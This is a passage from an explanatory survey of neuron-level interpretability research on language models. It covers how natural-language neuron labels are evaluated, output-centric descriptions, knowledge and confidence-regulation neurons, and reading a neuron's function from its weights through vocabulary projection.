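In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, published earlier by Bills and colleagues. They began with an observational test on 300 neurons, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text matched the description.

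On average, neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the firings in the test fitted the description. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. So the descriptions are informative, but even the ones GPT-4 scored highest are often wrong. The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations.

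Some of the errors suggest a better description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and some of the days it failed to fire on had no "on" before them. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", stayed about as active when the researchers replaced words like "negligible" with opposites like "drastic", so it may respond to the size of a change in general. Of 100 descriptions that didn't cover some of their neuron's firings, at least six left out opposites in this way.

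The intervention test needs a task in which the correct answer depends on the concept. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron whose description is about years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

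If $s$ is the prompt that supplies the activation, $b$ is the prompt that receives it, and $z$ is the neuron's activation on $s$, the description passes when

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $M(s)$ is an ordinary run of the model on $s$, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is a run on $b$ with the neuron's activation set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the two sides match.

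The tasks included completing "The capital of Canada is" and finishing "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". For each task, the researchers used 256 pairs of prompts built from at least 30 words that GPT-2 XL handled correctly. They expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they swapped groups ranging from 1% of the ranked neurons to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, and by how active each neuron was on the relevant words in the test prompts compared with other words.

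Groups chosen by activation changed the answer far more often than the others. Groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed it about as often as random groups, except for those chosen by descriptions about numbers, which changed it somewhat more often. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that ranked highest by activation produced 80% of the effect. In middle and later layers, swaps changed answers only when they covered several consecutive layers. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer. They conclude that anyone using GPT-4's descriptions to choose which weights to edit might as well choose at random.

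That conclusion is reasonable for editing, but some neurons with correct labels would also fail the test, because both prompts in a pair contain an example of the concept. A neuron that fires equally on every year has the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping it changes nothing, even if later layers use it to identify the token as a year. The swap between the prompts about Italy and France had the same limitation. The results are therefore strong evidence that the descriptions do not pick out neurons that distinguish one year or country from another, but weaker evidence that those neurons do not signal the general concept. The success of the activation-based groups is also partly automatic, since swapping a neuron that is inactive on both prompts has no effect.

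### Labels made from inputs and labels made from outputs

A label made from a neuron's top-activating examples contains no information about the neuron's output, so it often predicts the output badly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with labels made from outputs. In each of its three methods, a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes the label from a different kind of evidence.

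- MaxAct, the usual method, supplies the sentences that activate the neuron or SAE feature most.
- VocabProj supplies the tokens that the unit most strongly promotes and suppresses according to vocabulary projection. It uses only the model's weights.
- TokenChange forces the unit to a high activation on 32 random passages and supplies the tokens whose scores change most.

They gave every description two tests. For the input test, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the unit's highest activation in each sentence was greater, on average, for the first five than for the unrelated five.

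For the steering test, the researchers gave the model open-ended prompts such as "I think that", held the unit at a chosen activation for every token, and let the model write up to 25 tokens. Three prompts and four activation values gave 12 short texts per unit. They did the same with two other randomly chosen units, and Gemini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the first unit's description. Random guessing would be right one third of the time.

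The same activation value might barely affect one unit's output and overwhelm another's, so the researchers chose four values, two positive and two negative, that changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

#### Results for neurons

The study randomly sampled 2,560 neurons from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For these neurons, it also used labels from MaxAct++, an improved form of MaxAct in which a pipeline writes several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. On the input test, 89.8% of MaxAct++ labels passed, compared with 71.2% of VocabProj labels, but on the steering test, labels based on outputs did better than labels based on inputs.

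However, even the better output labels often failed to identify what a neuron did to the text. Steering scores reached only 45 to 50% for units in feed-forward layers, including SAE features, compared with about 66% in the residual stream, and some methods scored only about 40% on neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward units are harder to steer because their layers change the residual stream gradually.

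The neurons' high input scores are also not directly comparable with those of SAE features. A neuron's average activation will almost always differ slightly between two sets of five sentences, so even a meaningless label should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is usually inactive, and if it stays inactive on all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the label fails.

#### Results for SAE features

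Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested 8,160 SAE features from three models. These are the results for three of the groups, as percentages of descriptions that passed:

| Source of the description | Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward: input | Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward: steering | GPT-2 small, residual: input | GPT-2 small, residual: steering | GPT-2 small, feed-forward: input | GPT-2 small, feed-forward: steering |
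|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, evidence combined | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Of the three single methods, MaxAct clearly has the highest input-test score in every group, though combining the evidence from all three gives a higher score still. The single methods' steering scores differ by only a few points, with a margin of error of two to three points, and MaxAct is even slightly ahead on GPT-2's residual stream. Output labels have a clearer advantage on the steering test in the study's main results, where the gaps between methods are often large, up to 15 to 30 points.

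Combining evidence from inputs and outputs usually gave the best labels. For Gemma-2 2B, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The main exception was that MaxAct++ beat every combination on the input test for neurons, probably because its pipeline selects labels by how well they predict activations.

TokenChange has a built-in advantage on the steering test because it makes its labels by forcing units to high activations, as the test does. This matters little to someone who wants a label for steering, but it makes the result less surprising. VocabProj lacks this advantage because it never runs the model, so its successes show that some of a unit's effect on the text can be predicted from its weights. Both methods also need much less compute than MaxAct. For all the feed-forward features of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj is estimated to need about 140 times less,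 and TokenChange almost 400 times less.

### How often the two descriptions agree

One feature in the study was active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition, and when active it promoted words related to war. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To see how common such cases are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half from feed-forward layers and half from the residual stream.

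| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both describe the same thing. |
| Composition | 23% | They describe different aspects that make sense together. One feature responded to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. |
| Abstraction | 23% | The output description is a more general version of the input description. |
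| Different | 13% | They have no clear connection. One feature responded to notable places and organisations, but its output description was about self-reflection and purpose. |

The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both the input and the steering test, so bad descriptions are unlikely to explain most of the differences. In 59% of cases, the input description would have given an incomplete or misleading idea of the feature's effect on the model's output. The sample contained no neurons, and the proportions may well be different for them.

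A feature with a simple output can also have inputs that are hard to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description. An explainer can describe the output by finding what the words have in common, but to describe the inputs fully it would have to work out roughly what the model had computed up to that point.

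They measured how well a description fits a unit's effect with an intervention score. If $z$ is the description, $i$ a text that the model writes under the intervention, and $g$ a text it writes without one, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

A second language model estimates the probabilities, which measure how likely the description is, given the text. A positive score means the description fits the altered texts better than the ordinary ones. Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they compared interventions at a fixed strength. A strong enough intervention makes a model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and those words are easy to describe.

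For SAE features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues compared intervention scores with scores from a marked-token test like the one Heap and colleagues used. The correlation was slightly negative, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their outputs. Researchers should therefore not dismiss a feature as uninterpretable because nobody can describe what activates it. Each feature had a separate description for each test, so the result is not evidence that an accurate input label makes bad predictions about outputs.

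Descriptions of features from a randomly initialised SAE, and descriptions assigned to the wrong features, had much lower intervention scores than descriptions of the trained SAE's features. The comparison with the random SAE differs from that of Heap and colleagues because the language model was trained in both cases and only the SAE was random.

### Reviving "dead" features

MaxAct cannot describe a unit that is never active in the dataset. Researchers call such units dead, and they made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs. A feature that looks dead might still respond to inputs missing from the dataset.

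Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, listed as dead. The methods VocabProj and TokenChange could still produce descriptions of them, because both start from a unit's effect on the model's output. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on these descriptions, and the researchers made another 1,450 prompts by combining tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed. They counted the feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

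The researchers revived 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. One revived feature had a VocabProj description about gaming and players, and a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives" activated it. Forcing the feature to be active also made the model write about games. But in 73% of the successful cases, the prompt that worked was a single token after the marker that opens a text. This is an unusual context, so these cases do not show that the features do anything in ordinary text. The researchers also tried 1,600 prompts per feature and report no comparison with prompts based on unrelated descriptions, so some features might have responded to almost any large collection of short prompts.

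Separate evidence suggests that many features appear dead because of the dataset used to test them. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large Gemma 2 9B SAE were never active in 10 million tokens of web text split into passages of 256 tokens. The figure fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with text closer to the training data, even in short passages.

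### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers start from a behaviour and look for the neurons that contribute to it, so a neuron's label describes its effect from the start. Dai and colleagues did this for facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They gave a model fill-in-the-blank prompts about a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, and used an attribution method to find the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the correct answer. They called these knowledge neurons.

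Suppressing the neurons made the model less likely to give the correct answer, and amplifying them made it more likely. The neurons also tended to be active on other text that expressed the same fact. In two preliminary case studies, the researchers used the neurons to update or erase facts. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a match between activations and a concept, because the researchers changed the neurons and saw the answer's probability change as predicted.

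Researchers dispute whether these neurons store knowledge. Niu and colleagues, in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), say it is ambitious to claim that feed-forward layers store knowledge as well as simple patterns. They note similar earlier studies of neurons, including a causal analysis of how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. Suppressing a neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" would also make a particular word less likely, but few people would say that such a neuron stores knowledge.

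The experiments of Dai and colleagues do not rule out this objection. A neuron might raise the probability of "Ottawa" after certain patterns of words but play no part when the model uses the same fact in another way, such as working out which Canadian city contains the national parliament. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank questions with one-word answers, and that it was still unknown whether models could use the stored facts in reasoning. How the neurons interact was also largely unexplored. The results do support the narrower claim that the neurons help produce the correct answer to certain prompts.

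A convincing test also has to check what else changes. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) measures how much suppressing a set of neurons weakens the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survives. Both measurements are needed because suppressing a neuron that does nothing would leave all other knowledge intact. Neurons chosen by an earlier method disturbed other knowledge least, but they also weakened the target knowledge less. The researchers took this as a sign that those neurons were not strongly tied to any particular knowledge.

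### Personality neurons, probes and answers

An intervention can have a strong effect inside a model but a much weaker effect on its answers. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, measured both effects for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness. They used a personality questionnaire with 60 short statements, each belonging to one trait. For each trait, they looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were more active on that trait's statements than on the others.

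They then boosted the 30% of neurons most selective for one trait and suppressed the corresponding neurons for another. They gave the boosted neurons values from the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about their trait, and the suppressed neurons values from the 1st percentile of their activations on statements about other traits.

The first outcome was the reading of a probe, a linear classifier trained to identify a statement's trait from the residual stream. When the researchers changed neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, they moved its reading to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. Boosting alone rarely moved the reading to an unintended trait, but suppression alone often did, because it weakened the evidence for the correct trait without favouring any particular alternative.

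The second outcome was the model's own answer when asked to name the statement's trait. This time the researchers changed the most selective 30% of neurons across the whole model. The success rate was highest for Extraversion, at only about 50%. Attempts to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality" often produced "Extraversion" instead, and the effects for the other two traits were smaller. Changing only layer 16, which had worked well on the probe, almost never produced the intended answer.

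Much of this difference comes from how the two measurements work. The probe computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, and the selected neurons write directly into that stream, so a large enough change in their output will shift the probe's reading. The model's answer also depends on later layers, which may not use the change, or may use other information that the intervention didn't affect. A shift in a probe is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron contributes to behaviour. The same caution applies to the emotion neurons in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*.

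The study also measured behaviour only by which of five labels the model chose, so the results do not show whether these neurons would make it sound more extraverted in conversation. Harada and Hamada name open-ended text as a next step. The study used only 60 statements, so some of the selected neurons may respond to particular wording instead of a trait.

### Unusual activations and noisy judges

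Steering a neuron can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose the neuron's activation $h$ never exceeds 2 on real text, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 3)$, so the later neuron always outputs 0 on real text. If a researcher forces $h$ to 10, the later neuron outputs 7, and the model may start writing about something that $h$ doesn't normally affect.

Fixing the size of the change in the model's predictions doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse for some neurons. A neuron with little influence needs a more extreme activation to produce the same change, so researchers may push the least influential neurons furthest from their normal range. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried stronger steering on 800 features but kept the weaker settings because the scores were similar and the texts became more garbled. They also held the chosen value at every token, whereas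 a real neuron may be active on only a few. The prompt "I think that" also lacks the business context in which a feature like the one for "trade war" normally acts.

Huang and colleagues swap in activations from real runs of the model, which avoids extreme values, but the resulting combination of activations can still be unusual. If one neuron receives its activation for 2000 while the others keep theirs for 2023, later layers receive conflicting information that no single prompt would produce.

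Scores also depend on the language model that acts as judge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students repeat the steering test on 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using the model in place of human annotators. When six students rated descriptions directly, input labels again did better on inputs and output labels did better on outputs, although VocabProj's advantage on outputs was smaller than expected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still call the steering test fairly noisy and report that the output methods are sensitive to how the explainer's prompt is worded. Their methods may also miss features that are hard to express as words, such as one for a token's position in the text. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *FADE* that the field has no standard way of evaluating descriptions, so comparing pass rates from different studies is of little use.

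A description that passes all of these tests, like a large ablation effect, does not show how the neuron affects the output. A neuron that reliably makes a model write about war might raise the score of the token "war" directly, or it might write a signal that a later neuron combines with the word "trade" or "bidding". The description and its test score could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the neuron's write weights and the parts of the model that read what it writes.

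## Reading what a neuron writes from its weights

A neuron's write weights fix the direction of what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers can read that direction without running the model. They can compare it with the vectors the model uses to score tokens, the neuron's own read weights, or the weights of later components. These comparisons need no dataset, so they avoid the dependence on dataset choice that led to three unrelated labels for BERT's neuron 221.

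### From write weights to tokens

Vocabulary projection, which the labelling method VocabProj relies on, multiplies a neuron's write weights by the model's output matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$, so the projection gives each token a score:

$$s_t = u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derive what the score means. A model turns its final scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream $x$, then

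$$p(t) \propto \exp(u_t \cdot x)\,\exp(a\,s_t)$$

The neuron multiplies each token's share by $\exp(a\,s_t)$ before the division. The score $s_t$ is the same for every input, while $a$ varies.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, all equally likely at first. The neuron's write weights are $(1, -1)$ and its activation is 0.5.

| Token | Output vector $u_t$ | $s_t$ | Change in the token's score | Probability before | Probability after |
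|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 0) | 2 | +1 | 33% | 55% |
| tea | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | +0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 33% | 12% |

The neuron raises the score of "tea", but the probability of "tea" stays about the same because the neuron raises the score of "coffee" more. Probabilities depend only on the differences between tokens' scores, so a neuron that raised every score equally would not change them.

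To test whether real projections are meaningful, Geva and colleagues took 10 random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and of a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns in each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom". The students connected 37% of GPT-2's top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. As with BERT's random directions, people saw patterns in the random vectors' lists, but much less often than in the neurons' lists.

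An intervention gives better evidence that the lists reflect what neurons do. The researchers chose just 10 GPT-2 neurons based on what the neurons promote. When they increased these neurons' contributions, the toxicity of the model's text fell by almost half.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2 neurons by the shape of their projections. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens and leave most others alone, while suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was much the same in five GPT-2 models and five Pythia models.

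### Neurons that suppress what activates them

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for token detectors, which are neurons that respond to a particular token whatever comes before it. To qualify, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens (five at most) was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. These are two of them, with projection scores in brackets:

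| | "Weather" neuron, layer 5 | "School" neuron, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Activated by | weather, Weather | school, schools, School, schooling |
| Promotes | patterns (0.11), conditions (0.10) | girl (0.10), boy (0.09), district (0.09) |
| Suppresses | weather (−0.07), "bart" and "antry" (−0.08) | School (−0.15), schools (−0.14), school (−0.13) |

"School" is about as accurate as a description of the neuron's input can be, since it passes a strict test in both directions. But it would have the wrong sign as a description of the output, because according to the projection, the neuron makes "school" less likely and "district" more likely.

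This makes sense because the residual stream at the word "school" starts as the vector for "school" and has to end up as a prediction of the next word, which is seldom "school" again. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove information about the current token while adding candidates for the next one. More than 80% of token detectors write away from the tokens that activate them, whereas random write weights would do so only about half the time. The interpretation assumes that the vector representing a token at the input resembles the one that scores it at the output. Otherwise, writing away from the output vector for "school" would not erase the input vector.

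Suppression neurons at the other end of a model can be just as misleading. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely tends to be active just before a year. Someone reading its top examples would see years following the active token and might well conclude that the neuron predicts them. The researchers suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them alone.

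Gurnee and colleagues argue that late layers both promote and suppress tokens. This revises Geva and colleagues' earlier proposal that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens.

### Comparing read weights with write weights

In both cases, researchers compared a neuron's write weights with its activations. Gerstner and Schütze instead compare the write weights with the read weights, so they can classify every neuron in a model without running it.

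In their running example, the residual stream already points towards "review" as the next token. An ordinary neuron with one read vector might detect this direction. If the cosine similarity between its read and write weights is close to 1, it adds more of "review", which they call enrichment. If the cosine is close to −1, it subtracts "review", which they call depletion. If the cosine is close to 0, it writes something else.

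Gated neurons have two read vectors, so there are three cosines to consider. The scheme works as follows:

1. Compute $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ and keep its sign.
2. Compute $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$ and ignore its sign, which flips under the harmless reversal of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$.
3. Treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is above 0.5.
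4. Assign one of six classes. The remaining cosine, between the two read vectors, only determines whether the neuron is a typical or an atypical member of its class.

In the table, the second direction in the example is "the next token should be a verb".

| Class | $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$, ignoring sign | What a typical neuron does in the example |
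|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | If "review" is present, adds more of it |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | If "review" is present, subtracts it |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | If a verb is expected, strengthens the evidence for or against "review", whichever is present |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | If a verb is expected, weakens the evidence for or against "review" |
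| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | If "review" is present, adds it when a verb is expected and subtracts it when one is not |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | Writes a direction unlike either of those it reads |

Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = 2$ because a verb is likely, and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = 1$ because "review" is present. Its activation is Swish(2) × 1 ≈ 1.76, so it adds "review". If a verb is somewhat unlikely, so that $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = -1$ while $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is still 1, the activation is Swish(−1) × 1 ≈ −0.27, and the same neuron slightly subtracts "review".

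Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ was positive in early-middle layers and negative in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction they read. This share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Two random vectors with thousands of coordinates almost always have a cosine near zero, so this alignment between input and output weights is not due to chance.

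The shift towards depletion does not occur in every architecture. In GPT-2, neurons that write against what they read are mostly in early layers, and the OPT token detectors are in the first half of the model. Neither GPT-2 nor OPT uses gated neurons. Results about what neurons write in one model family may therefore not apply to another.

A neuron's input and output can also be different concepts even when the cosine between them is large. Cosines between read and write weights rarely exceed about 0.8, so an enrichment neuron usually adds something related but new. For example, it might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Conversely, two vectors at right angles can both detect the same concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in several of the neurons they examined. It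 makes detection more precise, because the neuron only has a large positive activation if both checks succeed. It also means that some "conditional" neurons have no separate condition.

They suggest that enrichment neurons add related information to a concept early on and that depletion neurons remove what the final prediction doesn't need. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

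Some neurons have a large effect on predictions even though their projection is almost uniform across tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights were the 15th largest in the model, but its effect on token scores was the most uniform of any neuron. Training penalised large weights, so these should have shrunk unless they were useful. The neuron can't act through later layers, because it is in the last one.

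The explanation lies in a step that vocabulary projection usually leaves out. Before multiplying the residual stream by the output matrix, the model normalises it by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}$$

Suppose a neuron writes a large vector in a direction that $W_U$ almost ignores. The vector adds next to nothing to any token's score, but it makes $\text{sd}(x)$ larger, so the model divides everything else in the stream by a larger number. If the standard deviation doubles, all the scores are halved:

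| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Score with the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so Gurnee and colleagues call such units entropy neurons. When they increased the activation of the one in GPT-2 medium, entropy rose and the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. In some cases, a higher activation lowered entropy, and they warned that the real mechanism might be more complicated.

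*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism in GPT-2 small. They split the 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions and ordered them by how strongly the output matrix scales each one. The scaling falls almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions barely affect the matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

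They then replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the neuron's total effect. To get its direct effect, they repeated the ablation but kept the divisor in the normalisation step at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Because the two runs differ only in the divisor, this is strong evidence that entropy neurons work through normalisation. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

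The team also studied one of these neurons, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, on ordinary text by capping its activation at its mean. They found that the neuron makes the model slightly worse when its prediction is right but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model was sure that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently, and the neuron reduced the error.

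The same neuron becomes more active when a passage repeats itself, and it makes the model less sure that the repetition will continue. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat, entropy fell by as much as 70%. A label based on activations might well be "repeated text", which wrongly suggests that the neuron helps the model continue the repetition.

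Stolfo and colleagues describe another type of neuron that changes confidence, the token-frequency neuron. It raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a language model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, so "the" and "of" become more likely. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves predictions toward these frequencies and lowers confidence. Its write weights, however, suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, which seems like it should have the opposite effect. They explain that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. Someone who saw only the projection would probably have inferred the wrong effect, because the result depends on what the rest of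 the model already predicts.

### Separating the concepts in one weight vector

A polysemantic neuron's projection can mix several concepts in one list of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, present a method called ROTATE that tries to separate them. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values. If $z$ is the list of token scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

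$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high for a vector that strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

Two findings suggest that high kurtosis indicates a single concept. Other researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote one concept each, and the median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in Llama and the 95th in OLMo. Kurtosis is also close to zero in an untrained model and rises sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model has learned, unlike the description scores that failed to distinguish trained models from random ones.

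ROTATE starts with one of a neuron's weight vectors, $w$, and searches for a rotated version of it, $v$, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + \big(1 - \cos(v, w)\big)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the second penalises moving away from the original vector. The result is called a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. Without masking, nearly every search finds the same channel.

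One neuron in Gemma-2 2B has positive activations on technical text about negative and positive quantities, and negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The channels of its write weights suggest that it promotes words like "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and words like "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when its activation is negative. A single list of promoted tokens would not show that the neuron has two functions.

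Avrahamy and colleagues tested channels from the gate vectors, so this test concerns what neurons respond to, not what they write. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and some activating examples, then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. The table shows the share of channels that passed, with SAE features matched to the same neurons for comparison.

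| Source of the channels | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two SAE methods | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its channels failed in Gemma. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes and masks the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection, scored only 0.10 on a sample of 20 Gemma neurons. The raw list of tokens can therefore be a very poor guide, at least for read weights.

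In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97% of the tokens in ROTATE's channels ranked below the top 200 in the ordinary projection, with a median rank of about 122,000 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE does more than reorder the projection's list of tokens. But a token in the middle of that list has a score near zero in the original vector, so the case for the channels depends on tests of the neuron's behaviour.

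They also removed individual channels from the weights. Removing the gate channel most aligned with an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing other channels had little effect. This result is partly automatic because they chose the channel for its alignment with the input. For write weights, they fed the vector into the model in place of a word and had the model put it into words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24% more frequent. This shows that the channels separate information in the weight vector, but not what the neuron does to text when it is active in its own layer.

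Finally, ROTATE combines the channels of a neuron's two read vectors into a description of the neuron. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model judged whether this description or one based on activations better explained why the neuron was active on a given text. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred ROTATE's description to MaxAct++'s in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combines top examples and vocabulary projection. This fits the earlier evidence that top examples describe a neuron's peak better than the rest of its range. The judge considered only activations, so these comparisons don't test whether the descriptions predict the neuron's output.

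### What projection misses

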